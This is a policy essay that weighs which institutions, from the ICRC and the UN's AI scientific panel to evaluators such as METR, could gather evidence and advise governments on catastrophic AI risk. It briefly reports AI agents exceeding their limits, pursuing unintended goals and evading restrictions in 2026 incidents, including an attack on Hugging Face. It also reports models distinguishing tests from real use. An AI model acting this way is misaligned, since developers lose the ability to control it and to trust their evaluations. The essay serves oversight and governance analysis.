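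The ICRC's surgeons wrote their own records about patients in their own wards, but an authority on AI would have to ask the companies it examined for access. Its position would be closer to that of the ICRC's prison delegates, who insist on interviewing prisoners without witnesses. In November 2026, OpenAI accepted Apollo Research as one of four outside assessors. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to and may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI. OpenAI says the assessors will see some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data. Both accounts can be true, because a company can grant wide access and still set limits on it.

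An authority would also have to combine evidence from many companies. The UN panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The ICRC had a similar problem in 1997, when it proposed that all agencies report mine incidents on one form. METR has asked developers to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst.

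### A measure officials would accept

Catastrophic AI risk is most often expressed as experts' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The largest survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median rose to 10% when the question asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' failure to control AI. This is only one way the first outcome could happen, so it cannot be more likely, and many respondents evidently had no settled estimate.

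AI experts also disagree with skilled forecasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. Both exercises predate the agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

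The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by independent experts for about 30 governments, described the same division over loss of control. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts thought it implausible, others likely, and a third group thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

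Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity as preposterous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate fire risk from past fires, and an engineer can use physics to calculate the chance that a bridge will fail. Neither method works for extinction from AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement alone.

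This criticism is persuasive about the numbers, and some advocates of strict limits rely on them too heavily. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, cites the survey as evidence of a "substantial probability of human extinction". A median of 5% shows that many researchers take the risk seriously, but it does not measure the risk.

The UN panel has avoided giving a probability, and co-chair Maria Ressa said it included only findings with broad scientific consensus. The other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still dispute, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

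An authority could instead measure how well people control existing systems. The UN panel defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system. The authority could record how long developers take to notice that an agent has exceeded its limits, and how long they then take to stop it. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A government's security staff could check such figures, much as army doctors could check the ICRC's account of amputations.

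The figure would still describe only present systems. More capable agents might hide their actions better, so a good result one year would not guarantee a good result the next. The authority should also be careful about turning the figure into a pass mark, because governments rejected the thresholds in the ICRC's SIrUS project.

### A rule to judge by

The ICRC could argue that a weapon broke rules dating back to the nineteenth century. No comparable rule covers an AI system that acts outside its makers' control. International humanitarian law applies to what armies do with AI in armed conflict, but not to a company testing agents in peacetime.

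The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover since August 2026.

These duties govern how a company manages risk but set no limit on how much risk is acceptable. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lets each developer set its own criteria for that. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover an internal model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. The Act excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

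Most other commitments are voluntary. In Seoul in 2024, 16 developers promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, so each company again decides for itself. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord that includes independent assessment of their safety controls. In Paris on 9 November, seven developers, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, agreed to provide ways to interrupt their models and to have the models evaluated for loss of control. But the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

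In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposed limits that would apply to everyone. More than 200 people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. According to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, examples included banning AI systems from impersonating people or copying themselves. The signatories wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026, but governments are going to miss that deadline.

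The campaign has since reported agreement in its workshops on six areas for red lines:

- mass manipulation;
- children's safety;
- loss of control;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons.

These are subjects for rules, but most still need a definition that a court or an inspector could apply. The ICRC's long argument over the word "primarily" in the definition of a mine suggests how much work that would be. "Loss of control" would be harder to define than a mine, because AI agents can exceed their instructions in trivial ways as well as dangerous ones.

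National laws do not yet provide the missing standard either. The call's supporters mostly want developers to show that a model lacks certain dangerous capabilities before they release it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governance in those jurisdictions did not fit this approach well. The ICRC could show that many states already followed a rule before it asked the others to accept it, but an AI authority would have few such examples.

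### An answer to the strategic and economic case

Officers could study how well mines had served their one main use, but advanced AI has many uses. The UN panel credits it with speeding up drug and vaccine development, and more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares limits on AI with environmental treaties as well as nuclear ones, because countries would be giving up short-term economic benefits.

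Governments also want AI for its military and economic power. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Each could fear that the other would use a pause to catch up or pull ahead. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants limits on AI, points to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. ControlAI attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. But the Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe.

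Governments that share a fear can still disagree about what each should give up. Major powers accepted limits on weapons most readily when they lost little by them. The same pattern would favour narrow limits on AI, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission, which few companies need. A limit on training more capable models would be a much greater sacrifice. It would also require inspections, because a government cannot find out what a rival is training as easily as a surgeon can find out that an army has laid mines.

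The ICRC relied on retired officers to answer other soldiers. An AI authority would need people who had built AI systems and run companies, and could say what companies would lose under a particular restriction. Former employees have spoken mostly about the danger. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in September 2026 that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Such a statement may alarm a minister, but it does not help answer a trade department that expects a restriction to send investment abroad. The closest equivalent to the ICRC's study of 26 conflicts would be a review of projects that companies delayed or restricted for safety reasons, showing what they lost as a result.

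### A seat where rules are written

The ICRC could propose wording because governments were already negotiating. In early December 2026 there were no treaty talks on catastrophic AI risk. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, but it is a forum for discussion. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries in November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.

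That same month, Kommersant reported that five years of talks on AI safety had brought no progress. It cited AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI, for the view that rules are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. An agreement without them would leave out nearly all the leading developers. The ICRC could support a mine ban without the major powers because the states that joined still had mines to give up and land to clear, but most countries have no advanced AI models to restrict.

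Companies currently write many of the rules for their own AI systems, so an authority might first need a role in their decisions and in the bodies that set technical standards. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, an authority would have to prepare its proposals in advance. The ICRC could respond quickly to the 2006 war in Lebanon partly because it had already worked on cluster munitions for years.

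### Distance from every party

A body dealing with AI would have to be independent of developers, rival governments and campaigners. Independence from developers is difficult because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. The UN panel includes Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. Its co-chair, Bengio, supported the call for red lines and, according to Segerie, one of the call's organisers, presented it at the UN Security Council.

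Neither fact shows that the panel's findings are biased. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not approve what they write. But a company that disliked a finding could point to Bengio, and a campaigner to Barral, as some governments point to the ICRC's list of donors.

The ICRC also protects its neutrality by condemning a weapon without naming who used it. That would work less well for AI. With only a few leading developers, readers could often guess which one was involved. The developer's choices in training and supervising a system may also have caused the failure, and others need to know about those choices to prevent another one.

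An authority would also have to investigate without assuming that catastrophe is likely, because a body that could only report that AI was dangerous would persuade few sceptics. The ICRC's surgeons recorded bullet wounds as well as mine wounds, so their figures could have shown that mines were no worse than bullets.

### Does the comparison with weapons hold?

The ICRC's work on weapons bans comes when governments are still deciding whether to promise anything. Most writers who compare AI with weapons look instead to nuclear inspections, which check whether states are keeping promises they have already made. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature, much of which draws lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest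 precedents for binding limits on AI.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compares AI directly with weapons bans. It traces the idea of red lines partly to humanitarian law and to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, and describes all these bans as claims that some risks are categorically intolerable. That description fits mines poorly, because the ICRC and its officers compared the harm mines caused with their limited military use and argued that the harm was greater.

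*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. It cites the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting before a threat exists.

Blinding lasers are the best example for people who think foreseen harm can be enough for a ban, because governments banned them when they had hardly any victims. The ICRC argues that governments must prevent nuclear harm because nobody could adequately relieve it. That argument might also apply to AI, since by definition people could not reliably stop a system they had lost control of. The ICRC already makes a limited version of it. According to ABC Color, the ICRC said in November 2026 that AI systems were showing their potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them, and that this made rules on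 autonomous weapons more urgent.

But the harm from lasers was easier to foresee, because eye specialists understood the injury and the weapons already existed. The argument against nuclear weapons started from the destruction of two cities. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents pursued goals their developers did not intend and evaded restrictions, which is an early part of the danger from loss of control. Nobody has observed the later steps that would lead to mass death.

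The opposing view is that the ICRC's authority came from treating victims and applying established law, and that an AI body would have neither source of authority. The ICRC could credibly predict the effects of new weapons because it had been right about earlier ones, and it already had an observer seat and legal duties. Autonomous weapons give this view some support, because records of the wounds they cause are scarce and the ICRC, despite its reputation, has not obtained a commitment to binding rules on them. Nuclear weapons also support it, because no state that has them has joined the ban, even though the harm they would cause is foreseen.

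This objection is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, doctors would understand the kind of harm it caused, and a treaty already bans such weapons. An authority could ask what the existing ban requires of AI developers, as the ICRC asks what the general rules require of armies. For loss of control, the authority would first have to help create the rule.

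Other critics think the risk is too speculative to justify such a body. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. They class catastrophic loss of control as speculative, meaning nobody yet knows whether its probability is greater than zero. They prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens, such as better cyber defences. They also fear that strict limits would concentrate AI in a few hands, which could make society more fragile.

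The 2026 incidents weaken the claim that agents act against their developers' wishes only in the laboratory. They do not refute the claim about catastrophe, and basic security failures explain part of what happened. The UN panel noted that OpenAI had overlooked basic precautions.

If the critics are right, a body that assumed a catastrophe was coming could lead governments to adopt costly limits needlessly. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that reduce uncertainty, including better evidence about how AI systems behave. A body that collected such evidence and was free to report that the danger was small would serve that purpose, and it could start work before governments agreed on the size of the risk.

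## Which bodies could do that work

Several organisations gather evidence on catastrophic AI risk or advise governments about it, but none meets all six requirements. The organisations with the widest membership rely on other people's research, and those that have worked inside AI companies needed the companies' permission.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add briefs on particular subjects. It assesses existing research and has no right to enter a company or demand records. Its mandate does not cover military AI.

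The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel.

The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against the list. China, Russia and most American allies supported it. Lauren Lovelace, for the United States, said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov.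 It complained that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has rejected this panel from the start, although two American and two Chinese experts sit on it. The ICRC, by contrast, obtained its observer status in 1990 without a vote and with American support.

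The UN provides staff for its Scientific Panel on AI from its existing budget. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, have also contributed. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objected that the panel's first report named these donors but not how much they gave, and that naming donors is not enough to manage their influence.

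In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The ties had not stopped the panel from publishing a brief that was hard on OpenAI four days earlier, but they still give a government or company that dislikes a finding an easy way to dismiss it.

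Clear working rules would help the panel answer such complaints. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. At the February vote, Britain asked the members to agree on procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement, and to publish them. The first report states only that it reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point.

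The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its report in about three months and released it in July. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the Hugging Face attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), followed in September. In it, Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal the developer did not intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had been present that summer. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to relax. The three conditions are a useful start on a measure,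 because government engineers can check which of them a given safeguard removes.

China has been friendlier to the panel than the United States has. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, summarised the July report without criticism. China's delegate had asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, so Chinese support for the panel need not mean support for limits on advanced AI.

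Some critics think the panel is too close to the industry's way of thinking. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objected to the statement that AI systems "learn from experience" because it leaves out the people who build them. Likewise, an accident investigator's finding that agents adopted goals of their own is incomplete unless it also covers how the company trained them.

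The panel presents its work at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, next in New York in May 2027. The meeting's chairs will consult governments on "common understandings", so the panel will be heard there, but the meeting will not negotiate a treaty. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whereas governments cannot end the ICRC in this way.

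The UN has also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which outsiders could confuse with the panel. The commission works on widening access to AI. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

### The International AI Safety Report

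Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It appointed Yoshua Bengio as chair, has paid for the work, and has staffed the secretariat from its own AI institute. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* describes an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The panel advises Bengio, but the writers decide what to publish. Under the rules, they must acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

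More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They reported that AI models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less trustworthy. They also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because the companies could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Like the UN panel, they made no policy recommendations.

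Governments give this work only limited backing, since naming an adviser does not commit a country to the findings. China took part in both editions, while the United States backed the first but declined to back the second. British funding is less of a weakness than it might seem, because few governments have accused the project of serving British interests, but Britain could stop the project by ending that funding.

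A larger weakness is overlap with the UN panel. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel's July report cites the 2026 edition of his other report, so a minister who finds them in agreement does not have two fully independent opinions. In October, Bengio also signed an open letter, reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), in which about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards for advanced AI. Yann LeCun did not sign, and has blamed the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering.

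Bengio is entitled to his opinion, and his prominence is one reason governments read the reports. The ICRC partly separated research from advocacy, since Coupland had published on mine injuries for several years before the organization called for a ban.

### National safety and security institutes

Some governments have set up institutes to test AI models and get their own evidence. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. Ministers or officials appoint their heads, and taxpayers fund their work.

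The British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, some before release. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. Its researchers had also found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, though some safeguards took much longer to break than before. Another government's specialists could try to reproduce these findings, so the institutes come closest to providing a measure that officials accept.

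The institutes depend on both companies and the American government for early access to models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own non-American staff, from some of its models, according to Rudaw. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide until the department lifted the order on 30 June. The US government also blocked American companies from giving the British institute early access to models until 11 October. A foreign institute can therefore lose access to the most advanced systems because of a decision in which it has no say.

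The institutes also work for governments that compete over AI. When the American centre was renamed, the Commerce Department told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the result as proof of American dominance. The tests may have been sound, but a Chinese official would have had little reason to accept them as neutral.

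Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. They have run joint tests, which could reduce the suspicion that one government shaped a result. China is not a member and has its own equivalent body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, and it now says it works on the measurement and evaluation of advanced AI. This narrower focus may keep the United States involved, but it takes the network further from advising on limits.

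### Evaluators inside the companies

Of these bodies, independent evaluators have seen the most first-hand. METR, whose staff worked on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face attack, is an American non-profit with its own board. It is funded by donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models.

METR has also produced a measure that other bodies use. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In July the UN panel cited a study of this kind to show that this length had been doubling every four to seven months. Officials can understand the measure without having an opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction. But it measures what a system can do, and a more capable system is not necessarily harder to control.

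In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could watch how a company trains and supervises its models, whereas a team that visits after an accident mostly sees records. They might also notice a problem before it causes harm, as Red Cross delegates can when they visit a prison regularly.

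The pledges do not give evaluators a right of access. The companies choose the evaluators and agree the terms with them, and OpenAI's November agreement with four assessors lets it withhold some information. A company could also end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. The White House accord of September does not prevent this, because it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

An evaluator in this position has to decide what to do when a company restricts its access. The ICRC states in advance when it may speak out in public. The evaluator could similarly promise to announce any refusal of access, so that its silence would be some evidence that no company had refused.

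Evaluators have little connection with governments outside the United States and Europe. METR could test Chinese models such as DeepSeek's because their developers had published them, but it has not had comparable access inside a Chinese company. Many evaluators have also worked at AI companies or share donors with groups that campaign on AI risk. They need the technical experience, but sceptics can question their independence from both the companies and the campaigners.

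### Could the ICRC do it?

The ICRC already has much of what the other candidates lack. Governments know it, its observer seat is secure, and its staff have long experience of confidential access. In October 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross bodies adopted by consensus a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in armed conflict. The United States and China both belong to that conference, so the ICRC can still get them to accept the same text on a digital subject.

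The ICRC's mandate is the main obstacle, because international humanitarian law does not cover an AI agent that escapes from a company's test in peacetime. The ICRC could stretch its mandate by reusing its argument against nuclear weapons, that nobody could adequately help the victims, but it made that argument about weapons that had already destroyed two cities.

The ICRC also has no record of understanding AI companies, and in 2026 it was cutting thousands of jobs. If it took on a new role in a dispute between the United States and China, it could lose the trust of one of them, which would endanger its work for prisoners and the wounded. That risk is a good reason for the ICRC to refuse, even if governments asked.

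The UN panel is not allowed to study military AI, and the ICRC considers it mainly in relation to armed conflict. A powerful system that a defence ministry trains for use in peacetime therefore falls largely outside the remit of both. Weapons reviews would not close this gap, because a system for planning or hacking may not count as a weapon.

### Doctors and the bomb

Members of a profession can sometimes speak to both sides when governments cannot agree on an official body. In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. National groups of doctors joined and funded most of its work through dues and donations. The founders argued that medicine could do almost nothing for the victims of a nuclear war, so doctors had a duty to help prevent one.

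The doctors relied on what was known about Hiroshima and on the number of burn beds in a modern city. They had no access to secret military information and did not need it. In June 1982 American and Soviet members discussed the medical effects of nuclear war on Soviet national television, where viewers seldom heard such frank talk. By 1985, when the organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize, it had well over 100,000 members in about 40 countries.

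Lown also pressed both governments to stop testing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, paused Soviet tests from August 1985 to February 1987. In his 1987 book *Perestroika* he praised the doctors and wrote that their scientific evidence left no room for political games. This is unusually direct testimony from a head of government, but a test ban also suited Soviet policy at the time. The Reagan administration dismissed the pause as propaganda and kept testing.

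Some Western politicians thought the organisation naive or worse. Chazov treated Soviet leaders and sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee, and in 1973 he had signed a letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. The organisation had members on both sides, but the Soviet ones could not freely criticise their own government. A joint group of American and Chinese AI scientists would face the same difficulty.

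The doctors' standing had limits. They later helped persuade the World Health Organization to ask the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. In 1996 the Court refused to answer because the question lay outside a health agency's competence, but it answered a similar request from the General Assembly the same day. The doctors' most lasting contribution may be the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which their Australian branch started in 2007.

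In 2023 several doctors and public health experts, some from Lown and Chazov's organisation, called in *BMJ Global Health* for a moratorium on self-improving general AI until governments had regulated it. Doctors have authority on deaths linked to chatbots and on what an engineered disease would do, but they have no more expertise on loss of control over AI than other educated people.

Computer scientists are in a better position to repeat what Lown and Chazov did. Western and Chinese researchers, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, have met since 2023 as the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements on dangerous capabilities. They have been able to agree on some risks, but their meetings have not yet led to anything like Gorbachev's pause.

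### The Holy See

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, differs from the other candidates because it is a party to weapons treaties. It takes part in CCW talks as a full member, was in the small group of states that led the Oslo process on cluster munitions, and ratified the TPNW on the day it opened for signature. Cardinals elect the pope, and the Holy See's money comes mainly from investments, property and Catholics' donations.

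Pope Leo XIV, elected in 2025, discussed AI several times in January 2026 alone. In his message for the World Day of Peace, he criticised leaders who hand decisions about life and death to machines. He told ambassadors that AI needed ethical management and rules that protect human freedom and responsibility. In a message on communications, he warned about chatbots that imitate human relationships and about the concentration of AI in a few companies.

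An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), also mentioned researchers' concern that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of humanity. But the popes' warnings mostly concern human dignity, work, truth and war. They give a government moral reasons to act but no way to judge how dangerous a particular system is.

Companies have found the Holy See easy to deal with. In 2020, Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed statement of principles such as transparency and responsibility, and the Vatican has held regular private meetings with technology executives. The companies gave up little by signing, since nobody inspects whether they follow the principles.

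The Holy See has had full diplomatic relations with the United States since 1984 but has none with China, partly because it recognises Taiwan, so a Catholic argument would carry limited weight in Beijing. Other faiths could widen the appeal. In July 2024, leaders of several Asian religions signed the Rome Call in Hiroshima. Religious leaders are perhaps most useful for keeping an issue in front of the public, as campaigners did with landmines.

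### Informing governments and inspecting them

Two older institutions often serve as models for an AI authority. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear facilities.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its scientists assess published research and, like the UN's AI panel, may not prescribe policy. Governments nominate experts, and elected scientists choose the authors from among them. The authors work unpaid, and a trust fund of voluntary government contributions covers most other costs.

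Unlike the AI panel, the IPCC has a plenary of all member states, which sets the rules and approves the summary for policymakers line by line. Tech Policy Press regards this as the IPCC's most serious independence problem, but governments find it harder to disown the result once they have accepted each sentence. The AI panel gave up that advantage for speed and freedom from political editing. It produced its first report in three months, whereas a full IPCC cycle takes five years or more.

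The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992. Global emissions kept rising for decades afterwards, so agreement on the science did not settle who should give up what. Governments that approve the IPCC's text can still leave, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw. Climate scientists could draw on public temperature records from many countries, but a few companies own most of the records an AI panel would need.

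The IAEA has the access that the AI panel lacks. Governments founded it in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. A board of 35 countries oversees it, and member states must contribute funds. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must accept its inspectors, who measure nuclear material and use seals and cameras to detect removal.

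Inspection rights can still leave large gaps. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments responded in 1997 with a protocol that allows wider access, but each state decides whether to join. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

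The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect. If an AI agency followed this model, the two countries with nearly all the leading developers could make the same choice, so the agency's rights would be weakest in the countries it most needed to inspect. Most countries accepted nuclear inspections after agreeing to do without nuclear weapons, and in return they could get help with nuclear energy. An AI agency would need a similar promise from countries and something to offer in exchange, such as access to advanced models or computing power.

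The IAEA is therefore a model for enforcing a limit on AI, but a body that still has to persuade governments to adopt a limit can learn more from the IPCC, the doctors and the ICRC.

### The candidates compared

The table leaves out the IPCC and the IAEA, which do not work on catastrophic AI risk.

| Body | First-hand evidence | Measure officials accept | Rule to judge by | Answer on costs | Seat where rules are written | Distance from every party |
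|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | None of its own | A definition of loss of control | None | Covers AI's benefits, not the cost of limits | Presents to an annual dialogue | Independent members; US opposition and donor ties |
| International AI Safety Report | None of its own | Summaries of others' tests | None | Little | None | British money; same chair as the UN panel |
| National institutes | Tests of some unreleased models | Good | National policy | Little | Through their governments | Each serves one government |
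| METR and other evaluators | Best, by permission | Good on capability | None | Little | None | Rely on companies for access |
| ICRC | Only from war | Good on wounds, untried on AI | IHL, in armed conflict | Has consulted soldiers, not companies | Observer at the UN and CCW | Strong; mostly Western funding |
| Doctors | Illness and deaths | Good on medical harm | Professional duty | None | Indirect | Good, if members can speak freely |
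| Holy See | None | None | Moral teaching | None | Full member of weapons treaties | No commercial stake; no relations with China |

The bodies have the fewest strengths in two columns, the rule to judge by and the answer on costs. More testing would not fill either gap.

### One body, several or none

The ICRC did much of its work in-house. Its surgeons could tell its lawyers what a weapon did, and the lawyers could take the findings to a conference that week. A single AI authority could work the same way, and ministers would know whose opinion to cite. It could also cover subjects that no current mandate covers, such as military systems in peacetime. The 400 scientists proposed part of such a body in October, with containment standards for the whole industry and a registry of serious security incidents.

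No government is close to creating such a body. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reported. The United States has rejected even a panel that is not allowed to prescribe anything. Relying on a single body would also be risky, because if a donor scandal or a wrong forecast discredited it, governments would have no other trusted source.

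Confidential access is another reason to divide the work. An evaluator inside a company will learn trade secrets and security weaknesses that the company wants kept private, so it would find it hard to lead a public campaign for limits as well. On landmines, the ICRC left public attacks on governments to the ICBL, and agreement between two such different sources was more convincing than a single report.

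If several bodies divided the work for AI, evaluators could collect evidence inside companies, the institutes could repeat tests, and the UN panel could combine the results. The ICRC would keep to armed conflict, and doctors and religious leaders would speak to the public. This would need little new law. But separate bodies are not automatically independent of each other, as Bengio's two chairs show, and each could assume that another was handling a difficult subject.

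Others see no need for an international authority. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. The American government considers AI a matter for individual nations. If LeCun is right that the incidents were engineering failures, ordinary security regulators could handle them.

A poorly designed authority might also do harm. Companies could cite a friendly assessor to fend off regulation. Governments could postpone decisions until a panel reached consensus, and the UN panel warns that clear evidence may come too late. For six years, the ICRC asked only for limits on cluster munitions, which shows that a respected body can slow progress on an issue.

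These objections are weaker against a body that only keeps records than against one that can stop projects, where a mistake would do serious harm. The records might even support LeCun's view.

The EU's AI Office could be a starting point because it already has the right to receive reports of serious incidents. It could publish totals and common causes without naming companies. But the reports may not cover internal models, and American officials might object to a European office holding American companies' records. A registry that began there would need the US government's cooperation to cover most of the field.
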